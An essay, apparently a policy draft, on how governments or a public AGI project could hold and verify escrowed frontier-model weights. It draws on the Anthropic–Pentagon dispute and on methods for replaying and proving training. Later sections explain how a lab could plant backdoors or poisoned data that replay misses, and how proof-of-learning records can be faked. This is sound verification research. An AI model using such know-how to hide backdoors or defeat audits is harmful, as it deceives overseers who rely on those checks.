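The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that private companies develop AGI under government safety rules, with shares open to investors around the world. People in other countries could share in the gains by owning part of a company, without a new international organisation to run the project. This only works if investors expect to keep what they own, so governments would need to reduce the risk of expropriation. On this view, a complete working copy in a government data centre is a bad sign, because a government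 that wanted to take over would already have the files and foreign shareholders would have little beyond a legal claim.

The best reply is that expropriation differs from a contract, as *Monsanto* illustrates. The company had given the government secret research data to get its pesticides approved. For data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law let companies protect their trade secrets, the Court found that the company could be entitled to compensation if the government shared the data. It had no such claim for data submitted later, because companies could by then see in the law how the government might use the material. A lab that signs a contract allowing the project to give its weights to a successor is in much the same position as a company that submitted data after 1978.

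The comparison is weaker if the lab has no real choice. Under MacAskill's plan, a lab in a member country might have to either work for the project or stop training frontier models. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a farmer's crop. A lab might argue the same about permission to continue its ordinary business.

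Where labs are free to decline, the parties can agree on a price for the rights before anyone buys chips. In the earlier example, the contract could give the project an option to buy the weights and training code for $14 billion, with the right to pass them to a successor. Investors would then make at least $4 billion if the project used the option, which is better than an uncertain court award. But with a fixed price, the project would get a bargain if the model turned out to be worth $40 billion and would not buy if it were worth $8 billion. The lab should therefore charge for the option, or ask for a price that rises with the model's commercial revenue.

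Even with an option, the lab could build a better model outside the contract. The project could require the lab to offer it new models no later than it offers them to other customers, and to add each one to the option at a price set by the same formula. If a lab refused, the project would at least learn before awarding the contract that the lab planned to keep its best work elsewhere.

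## What happened where a government already held a copy

Two AI labs have put frontier models inside classified American government networks. OpenAI's o3 began running on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified networks from 2024 until the autumn of 2026. Both models worked without any connection to their developers, but the government still depended on those developers for new versions. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its copy of Claude only until it could install other companies' models.

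### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced an agreement under which OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install o1, or another model from the same series, on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

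Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. On 28 August the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the three laboratories, announced that the machine was running OpenAI's latest reasoning models (NNSA, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3.

The model runs on NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips in Venado, which has 2,560 of them, rather than in OpenAI's data centres. Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, so someone must have brought a copy of the weights into the laboratory. In their announcements, OpenAI and Los Alamos didn't explain how, or say whether laboratory staff can open the files or can only query a sealed system.

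It is also unclear who looks after the model from day to day. The computer belongs to the laboratory, but OpenAI kept a role after installation. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. Depending on the contract, OpenAI's role could range from giving advice to vetoing some projects.

| What a public project would want to know | What the three announcements disclose |
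|---|---|
| Which model, and where | o3, on a government supercomputer |
| Who can use it | Scientists at three laboratories |
| Right to fine-tune or modify it | Nothing |
| Right to keep it when the agreement ends | Nothing |
| Right to newer versions | Nothing, though the January agreement left the first model open |
| Right to pass it to another company | Nothing |
| Training code, data or a full checkpoint | Nothing |

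Access to newer versions matters most when a copy stays in place for years. If Los Alamos has no right to them, it could still be using o3 in December 2026, more than a year after the laboratory called it OpenAI's latest. That may be fine for studying how plutonium ages, which is one of the planned uses. A government that wanted the most advanced models would need OpenAI to install a newer one.

OpenAI's installation of o3 on Venado shows that a leading lab will let one of its best models run on a government's machine. But Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and has correspondingly strong security, so OpenAI may not be willing to do the same for an ordinary ministry or a new international organisation. OpenAI may also have installed o3 under a licence that only lets scientists ask it questions.

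### Claude and the dispute with the Pentagon

Claude became part of the military's everyday work. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says the company was the first frontier lab to support military users on classified networks, and had done so since June 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

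Much of this was technically custody by contractors. Anthropic gave the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and the military accessed it through partners such as the data-analysis company Palantir. A public project using the same arrangement would need contracts with both the lab and the host, because the host might otherwise side with the lab in a dispute.

Anthropic's terms allowed most intelligence and military work but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to drop all such limits and permit every lawful use. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether they had used Claude in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary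 negotiating with Anthropic, took the question as a warning that the military could lose a system it had no substitute for.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced the designation. He signed it on 3 March under two laws. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by about 1 September.

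The threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that officials didn't think having the model was enough. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its two prohibitions, so only the contract bound the military to them. But violating them would have breached the contract, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude as it chose.

It may also have needed the lab's help. Training makes a model refuse some requests even when the contract allows them. The district court describes a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's work. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An agency with the weights might be able to train away such refusals itself, but only if it had the right to do so and people who knew how.

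The military kept using Claude after the designation, including in the war with Iran. By contrast, when the June 2026 export controls took effect on Anthropic's own servers, customers lost Fable 5 the same day. The copy in the government's systems therefore gave the Pentagon time to find a replacement.

But Anthropic wasn't trying to stop it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and on the day Hegseth announced the designation, the company promised a smooth transition. Nobody has yet tested what would happen if a lab cancelled the licence and demanded its model back.

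### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. In a court declaration on 17 March, he said the company was reasonably likely to alter the model or shut it off.

In sworn statements, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work replied that a deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own, and that Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military types into it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and its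 cloud providers test it and the Pentagon approves it.

The government offered no evidence against any of this. By 24 March Michael had dropped the claim about a shutdown and was warning about updates. The department's lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version by building in a fault that testers would miss.

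The evidence strongly favours Anthropic on the kill switch. It comes from the company's own employees, but the Pentagon controlled the networks, was auditing them for tampering and had good reason to contradict the company if it could. A public project can get the same protection by running its model on machines that the lab can't reach. It should also check for itself that its copy can start without the lab's permission each time, since otherwise the copy would not protect it.

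The worry about a poisoned update is harder to dismiss, because nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will do in every situation. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's "black box" model. The Pentagon would have the same problem with OpenAI's next update, and a public project would have it with every new model from its contractor lab.

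A customer that holds the current version can refuse an update it distrusts and keep using the model it has already tested. It would fall further behind each month, so refusing updates may be reasonable for a year but is not for a decade.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 27 August it ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also set aside one of the designations, because the law behind it covers sabotage and similar acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over the terms of a contract.

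Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges refused to suspend the designation. They noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates, and told both sides to explain whether the company could affect its models before or after delivery.

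On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the 2018 law doesn't require bad intent. It responded to the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

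The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. The appeals court did not dispute the California ruling under the narrower law, and neither court found that Anthropic could access a deployed model. They differed mainly on how much a customer's reliance on future versions should count, and that depended on the wording of two statutes.

The majority's remark about amber fairly describes what weights alone would give a public project. But the judges were deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, not whether a stored copy is worth having. A project that needs two years to change labs may find even a frozen model very useful in the meantime.

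On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). They argued that the ruling would let this and later administrations punish any company that fell out of favour. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant the request, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then, and the exclusion remains in force unless the court changes it.

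The dispute could also make custody harder to negotiate. Three days after Hegseth signed the designation, GSA released the first draft of its AI contract clause, which included a licence for any lawful government purpose. A lab deciding whether to hand over its weights will want to know what the government might do if they later disagree. The project could reassure the lab by listing the permitted uses in the contract and promising not to treat a disagreement about them as a security threat.

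### How long it took to replace Claude

Early estimates of the time needed to replace Claude ranged from minutes to 18 months, mainly because people were estimating different things.

| Estimate | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | *Scientific American*, in its own summary | Swapping one model for another on a classified network |
| 3 months or longer | Anonymous sources quoted by *Defense One* | Getting an equally powerful model onto classified networks |
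| 12 months or longer | The same sources | Replacing the capability |
| 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | Certifying a new system in place of an existing one |

The shortest estimate, that swapping models takes minutes, is the least well supported. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who said that swapping models was simple but didn't say it took minutes. In the same article, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that any replacement must pass strict security reviews and that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes months.

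Sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, published just before the designation, expected that the military would have to reorganize the data it fed into the models, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies, and check that the new models behaved as expected. Hardware was another obstacle to replacing Claude, which had reached the classified networks first partly because it was the easiest model to run on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud computing. Google ran its Gemini models on its own cloud and trained them on its own chips.

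Saunders's estimate, which he gave to Reuters in a report carried by Air Force Times, covers only certification. Other people quoted in the report described the work of rebuilding what staff had made with Claude. Palantir's Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and automated workflows written with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch away from Claude because they expected the two sides to settle, so the time it took reflects their reluctance as well as the technical work.

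On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had moved "months ago", he said (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether, after missing an end-of-August target, according to a Korean news story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

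The whole change therefore took about seven months from Trump's order. Maven probably took four or five months at most, so the estimate of three months or longer looks fairly accurate. Saunders' figure looks too high, unless the Pentagon let the new models run before it had finished certifying them. Michael didn't discuss that possibility.

It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster. But he led the failed negotiations, so he had reason to present the change as a success. A contractor told Reuters in the spring that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

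Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, which couldn't run custom agents or connect to email, rather than the replacement models. ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on the portal only on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In February a defence official had expected more frontier models there before the summer.

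### Using a model without developing it

The Pentagon could replace Claude in seven months because other companies had already built similar models. By July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI had each won a $200 million contract, as Anthropic had. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Replacing Claude didn't require its weights or any knowledge of how Anthropic trained it.

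Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon should never again rely on a single model. "I need redundancy," he said in March, and he wanted every supplier on the same terms. This supports the case for keeping several labs under contract, at least for a customer that can use finished products.

A public project with a model far ahead of all others could not copy this solution, and would need a successor to continue training from the old lab's files. Neither case involved such a handover. Los Alamos and the Pentagon wanted to use a finished model, and nothing in the laboratory's announcements or the California court's account suggests that either held training code, training data or a full checkpoint.

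The seven months are therefore a poor guide to how long changing contractor labs would take. The Pentagon had several willing new suppliers, a co-operative old one and an order from the president, but it still missed its deadline for the easier job of installing models that already worked.

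## Whether a deposit can be proved complete and usable

A contractor lab could make every delivery on time for four years and still leave its successor with files that don't work. For example, the training code might fetch a small program from the lab's own servers, and nobody outside the lab would notice until it switched those servers off.

Companies that hold software in escrow sell tests for this problem, but the standard check is hardly a test at all. According to Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ*, the company's staff opened each package and compared it with the supplier's own description. If the supplier had listed three CDs labelled A, B and C, they checked that there were three CDs with those labels. Customers had to order anything more thorough separately. (Iron Mountain has since sold its escrow business to NCC Group.)

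### How escrow agents test software

Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services* describes five levels of testing.

| Test | What the agent checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File list | The files open, contain no viruses and come with any decryption keys | Old or wrong files |
| Inventory | The deposit has build instructions and a list of the tools needed | Instructions that don't work |
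| Compilation | The source code turns into a working program on a fresh machine | A program that differs from the one the customer uses |
| Binary comparison | The rebuilt files match the customer's in size and structure | Faults that appear only in use |
| Full usability | The rebuilt program passes a series of tests in a copy of the live system | Whether new programmers could change it |

If the agent rebuilds the program on the developer's own computer, the build can succeed even when much of the deposit is missing, because that computer has years of installed tools on it. Iron Mountain therefore did the work away from the developer's office. Codekeeper's *What is software verification* lists faults that this kind of rebuild reveals, including build scripts that refer to internal servers and documentation that assumes knowledge nobody wrote down. An inventory would probably miss both,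 because every file on the list is present.

Some tests rely on the supplier's help. Escode's *Software Escrow Verification* describes a consultant who watches the supplier rebuild the software and turns the steps into a guide for the customer. This is a good way to record missing instructions, but an engineer who knows the product may fix a small problem out of habit without mentioning it. Escode recommends an independent build for customers who expect to hire a different developer.

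Even a careful supplier may be unable to deposit everything. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* (2004) calls this the flow-down problem and gives the example of a word processor that includes another company's spell checker. The supplier may not have the spell checker's source code, or may have no right to share it. The article suggests negotiating that right or, failing that, asking the other company for support or finding a substitute. A frontier lab has the same problem with licensed books, NVIDIA's closed software libraries and any grader that sends answers to another lab's model. The deposit should at least list these items, with version numbers, so that the successor knows what to buy, although tools that are easy to buy today may be off the market in five years.

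The only figures on failed deposits come from Iron Mountain, which sold the tests. It reported that over 76% of the deposits it analysed were incomplete, 92% needed more input from the developer before they would compile, and 38% had no configuration or build instructions. The figures are undated and cover only deposits sent in for analysis, so they may not be typical. But if the first two percentages describe the same deposits, at least 16% were complete and still needed the developer's help. A successor may not be able to get that help, especially if the original lab has gone bankrupt.

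A public project could treat every question the agent has to ask the lab as a defect in the deposit, and require the lab to add the answer. Baldia advises customers to settle in the contract how far the supplier must cooperate with a test and how long it has to fix what the agent finds. The customer and supplier should also agree on who pays. VITA's *Software Licensing and Maintenance Contracts* tells agencies that want the supplier to pay for escrow to say so when they invite bids, because suppliers usually treat it as an extra.

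### Five tests for a frontier model

Most of an AI deposit isn't source code that someone can compile, so a frontier model needs its own tests.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the weights and compare them with the deployed model | The deposit has the right weights | Everything else the successor needs |
| Serve the model from the deposit alone | The deposit can keep the existing service running | Whether anyone could train the model further |
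| Resume training from a full checkpoint | The code, data and optimizer state fit together | Missing tools for preparing new data |
| Train a small model, starting from raw data | The pretraining pipeline runs from beginning to end | Faults that appear only at full scale |
| Have an independent team complete a post-training run | Outsiders can improve the model | Gaps in the pretraining pipeline |

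Comparing hashes is the easiest way to check a deposit. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single weight changes it completely. The escrow agent hashes the deposited weights, someone hashes the weights on the live servers, and the results should match. If the lab's own staff do the live check, they could cheat by hashing the deposited file again. A project that rents the servers can run this check itself, and a secure enclave could certify the result elsewhere. The hashes will differ if the live model is a copy with rounded weights, so the lab should deposit that copy too, with the program that made it.

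A matching hash doesn't show that the model will start. To check, the agent copies the deposit to machines with no internet connection, where any program that depends on the lab's servers should fail at once. The agent follows the lab's instructions, sends the same prompts to the deposited model and the lab's own copy, and compares the answers. It also runs the same benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on both.

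Resuming training is a much better test of whether the parts fit together. The agent loads a full checkpoint, trains on the next stretch of data and compares the loss (the model's error in predicting the text) with the lab's log. A missing optimizer state should cause a spike in the loss. Using the wrong data may not change the loss noticeably, because two batches of similar text can produce nearly the same loss, so the agent should also compare the resulting weights with the lab's.

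### Why two copies of a model disagree

Even with all random choices turned off, the live model and a perfect deposited copy may give the agent different answers to the same prompt.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A large model adds up billions of numbers for each token. Changing the order usually changes the results only slightly, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, that can decide which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer may then be quite different.

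The order of addition depends partly on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the chip divides up its sums differently depending on the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this as the largest source of inconsistent answers. Willison quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that reached the same conclusion about nearly all hosted models. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found that spreading a model over a different number of chips also changes its output. A successor with its own data centre would almost certainly use a different number of chips.

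These effects can be large enough to make a test unreliable. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model varied by up to nine percentage points depending on batch size, number of chips and chip generation. An escrow agent who allowed for a difference that large could easily approve the wrong model.

It is better to remove the differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran ordinary, unmodified software and got identical results, down to the last bit, whenever the conditions were the same. The exceptions were some models with compressed integer weights, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, where parts of the chip added to a shared total in whatever order they finished. For everything else, the lab would need to record five things:

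- the exact model of chip
- the weights, in the format it serves
- how it divides the model among chips
- the version of each piece of software
- the batch size at each step

Most of these rarely change, so the lab could include them in the deposit with almost no extra work. The software versions are easy to neglect, but Cankaya found that moving between two versions of NVIDIA's software, CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, changed the model's internal numbers by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 did not change them.

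Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. It could be very useful for testing an old deposit if the original chips have become hard to find. But Cankaya tested it on a model with only 4 billion parameters, and it doesn't cover training.

The lab can also fix the order of addition so that it doesn't change with batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version of this method cut the number of tokens a server could produce by about 61.5%, and that the team behind the SGLang serving software later reduced the loss to about 34%. The report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large Chinese model, describes fixing the order throughout training and serving with minimal loss of speed. DeepSeek's engineers did this partly to make faults easier to trace, so other labs may also want to do it for reasons unrelated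 to escrow.

Fixing the order for one set of machines doesn't guarantee the same result on another. *BlockLock* (2026), for example, promises identical results only for a fixed combination of hardware, software and settings. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) achieved identical results across three generations of NVIDIA chips, but only for the model's linear layers, which do much of the multiplication. An agent who wants an exact match should therefore rent the type of chip the lab used, and a successor with newer chips should expect small differences.

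### Exact replay of training

Training is harder to repeat exactly than serving because the program also has to calculate how to change each weight. Often, many parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave each part its own total and combined the totals in a fixed order.

In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn, an AI infrastructure company, trained a model so that anyone can repeat any training step exactly on different hardware, including an ordinary laptop processor. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. To make the steps repeatable, they fixed the order of every sum, made the random numbers depend only on a seed and a position, and ensured that each step used the same text however many chips were running. They also published a hash for each step, so an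 auditor can repeat one and check whether the result matches.

This made training about five times slower than normal on 48 chips. Labs are unlikely to accept that for a frontier run. A contract could more reasonably require exact repetition on the same type of hardware, as in DeepSeek's system, and an escrow agent could use it if the project pays for matching machines.

### How close is close enough?

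If the lab didn't fix the order of addition, the agent has to decide how much difference to allow.

The simplest way to check the deposited copy of a finished model is to compare its benchmark score with the live model's, after running the live model several times to see how much its score varies. On a 1,000-question benchmark, repeated runs of a model that averages 80% should have a standard deviation of at most about 1.3 points, so a five-point gap between the live model and the deposited copy would be suspicious. A matching score is weak evidence that the two are the same, since many different models score 80%. The escrow agent should therefore also give both versions the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token. If each version generated its own text instead, one differing token could change everything after it.

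For training, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give a formula. Let *W*₀ be the checkpoint at the start of a segment, *W*₁ the lab's checkpoint at the end, and *Ŵ* the result when the agent repeats the segment. The error is

‖*Ŵ* − *W*₁‖ ÷ ½(‖*Ŵ* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the distance between two sets of weights. In words, the agent divides the gap between the two results by the average distance that the weights moved. If they moved about 10 units and the results are 0.5 units apart, the error is 0.05.

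The agent could rerun a few honest segments to measure the normal error, then set the limit slightly above it. With a higher limit, fewer honest labs would fail the check, but a lab would have more room to hide a small change to the data. Exact replay avoids this tradeoff because the limit is zero.

### How much of a training run can the project replay?

Suppose the project has 1,000 accelerators (AI chips), each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. Replaying a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take

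10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds

or about eight years. Replaying 0.1% of it would take 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

The 40% figure is slightly optimistic. Donaghy and colleagues measured 40.5% for ordinary training software on one eight-chip server, but only 26.6% across six servers with a slow network. At 26.6%, each segment would take more than four days.

Since the project can't replay everything, it should choose segments at random. The lab first hands over a hash of every checkpoint, which prevents it from changing them later. The agent then draws the segments and asks for the matching checkpoints and data. If the lab falsified a share *p* of the segments, the chance of catching at least one in *k* draws is

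1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The table assumes 1,000 segments of three days each, and that the agent always recognises a false one.

| Share of the run that is false | 1 replay (3 days) | 10 replays (29 days) | 30 replays (87 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

A month of replays should therefore deter a lab from inventing large parts of its record, but it would probably miss a small lie. Shorter segments make small lies easier to catch. If the agent divides the run into 10,000 segments that each take seven hours to replay, it can check 100 of them in the same month and has a 63% chance of catching a lab that falsified 1% of the segments. But the lab then has to keep 10,000 full checkpoints. For a model with a trillion parameters, each checkpoint takes up 12 TB, so the total would rise from 12 petabytes to 120.

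Random replay is a poor defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can be enough to plant one. If all of them fall in one of the 1,000 segments, ten replays have a 1% chance of finding it, and even then the change may be smaller than the limit the agent has set. They propose that many volunteers check different steps until they have covered the whole run, but a public project couldn't do that with a secret frontier model.

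Replaying the training run also does not detect harmful data that the lab has openly deposited. If the deposit includes poisoned examples, the agent will train on them and reproduce the lab's weights exactly.

### Proving where the weights came from

Researchers first proposed this kind of checking to settle ownership disputes. Under the scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a developer saves checkpoints during training and shows them to a verifier, who repeats the training between some of them. The record is meant to show that the developer trained the model rather than stealing its weights.

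Other researchers soon found ways to fake such records. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes attacks by someone who can alter the training data. Choi and colleagues explain that an attacker can construct examples that push the weights in any chosen direction, creating a convincing training path to a model that someone else trained. A contractor lab could always try this, because it chooses its own data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes records that pass verification even though they contain steps no honest training could have produced.

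Choi and colleagues designed proof-of-training-data to catch a developer that wants to hide what it trained on. The developer commits in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes it much harder to fabricate a training history afterwards. Models are unusually good at predicting text they have just seen, so the verifier checks for memorisation by testing each checkpoint on a sample of the text the developer claims to have used since the previous one. If the developer skipped much of that text, the model will predict it no better than text it has never seen.

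The method caught every known attack from the earlier research in tests on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters. It adds as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. At that rate, the extra computation for a run of 10²⁶ operations would still take the project's 1,000 accelerators about 38 days, but unlike random replay, the method can cover every segment.

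Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristic and accept that a verifier will almost certainly miss changes to a few training examples. The verifier must also see the weights, code and data, which is a serious obstacle for a regulator but not for a government with direct custody or an escrow agent whose contract allows testing.

### Checking a model nobody can open

Under threshold custody, the project can't inspect the deposit without asking several governments for their key shares. Zero-knowledge proofs could help, because they let a lab prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers in it.

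*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to prove that a hidden model was trained on a hidden dataset. The paper tested the method on small image-recognition models and a film recommender. At the highest precision, proving one training step on one image took 328 seconds, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The method reveals the model's architecture and, like replaying the training, can't show whether the data is poisoned.

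Language models are currently far too large for proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Even if each step of OPEN-1B took no longer to prove, all 80,957 would take 2.3 years.

Fine-tuning is easier to verify than full training because it can leave most of the weights unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that would reveal if a lab had used unapproved data, skipped an update or changed the training settings. Such proofs could be useful to a public project that had paid a lab to train an adapter on approved data.

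Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove how it was trained. The lab first commits to its weights so that it cannot swap them later. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the lab proves what score those weights achieve. For a model with 13 billion parameters, generating the proof for the operations they measured took 131 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second.

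The proof suits sealed deposits because the founders could test each week's delivery without opening it. However, it works on a rounded copy of the weights, so the project would still need to confirm that this copy came from the deposited file. A good score also provides no information about the training code or data.

### A perfect replay from an incomplete deposit

Suppose the lab deposits its pretraining data already cleaned, mixed, tokenized and ordered. With this data, the training code and the checkpoints, the escrow agent can replay any part of the run, and every result matches exactly.

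The successor now wants to train a new model on more recent text. It needs the programs that collect web pages, remove duplicates and filter out low-quality text, along with the larger pool of text the lab chose from. The agent never used any of these, so it had no reason to notice they were missing.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. To repeat a change to the weights, the agent needs only the model's recorded attempts and their scores, not the grader. A lab could therefore withhold every grader and still pass a replay of the whole reinforcement-learning stage. OPEN-1B has a milder version of this problem. Gensyn published the model's data, code and checkpoints, but the library that makes exact replay possible is proprietary, so another company would probably need Gensyn's permission to build a new model with it.

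A complete deposit can also fail a replay, perhaps because the lab replaced some of its chips halfway through and didn't record when. Replay is good evidence of what happened, but to find out whether the pipeline is complete, the project has to make something new with it.

Training a small model is a cheap way to start. The agent begins with raw text and adds a few thousand documents of its own, so that it has to run the cleaning programs and can't rely on the finished files. A model the size of OPEN-1B needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

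6 × 1.61 billion × 400 billion ≈ 4 × 10²¹ operations

That takes less than three hours at the assumed speed, although such a small model would be hard to spread efficiently over 1,000 chips. Labs train small models for their own experiments, and the agent can compare the result with those if the lab deposited their logs.

Some faults appear only in longer or larger runs. In one of Gensyn's runs, an error in the code for a low-precision calculation made the gradients rise gradually after about 116 billion tokens. An escrow agent who stopped a test at 50 billion tokens would have missed it.

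The most demanding test is to have an independent team use the deposit to improve the model at a new skill, such as reading legal documents in Korean. The team would have to write new tasks, run the graders, train the model and check that it was still safe, without contacting the lab. If the work needed 10²⁴ operations, or 1% of the original run, it would take the project's accelerators about a month. It would probably take longer in practice, because much of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently.

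If the team fails, the lab will probably blame the team. To prepare for this, the project can first ask the same people to repeat a published post-training run on an open model, such as one of the Allen Institute's. If they succeed at that but get stuck on the deposit, the deposit is more likely to be at fault, and their notes should show the lab what to add.

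## Whether a successor could carry on from the files

Even if the deposit is complete and the successor has every right it needs, it still has to keep the current model running for the project's users, improve that model, and train the next one. These tasks differ greatly in cost and in how much the successor's engineers have to know.

| Task | Chips, very roughly | What the engineers have to know |
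|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model running | A dozen for each copy | How to serve a large model |
| Improve it with further training | 1,000 for a month | How the old lab wrote and graded its tasks |
| Train the next model | 32,000 for three months | How to choose data, test designs on small runs and rescue a large run that goes wrong |

The first row assumes a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, and chips with 183 GB of memory. The weights alone then fill 11 chips, and a busy service would run many copies. The other rows assume 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, on accelerators that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. For the next model, that gives

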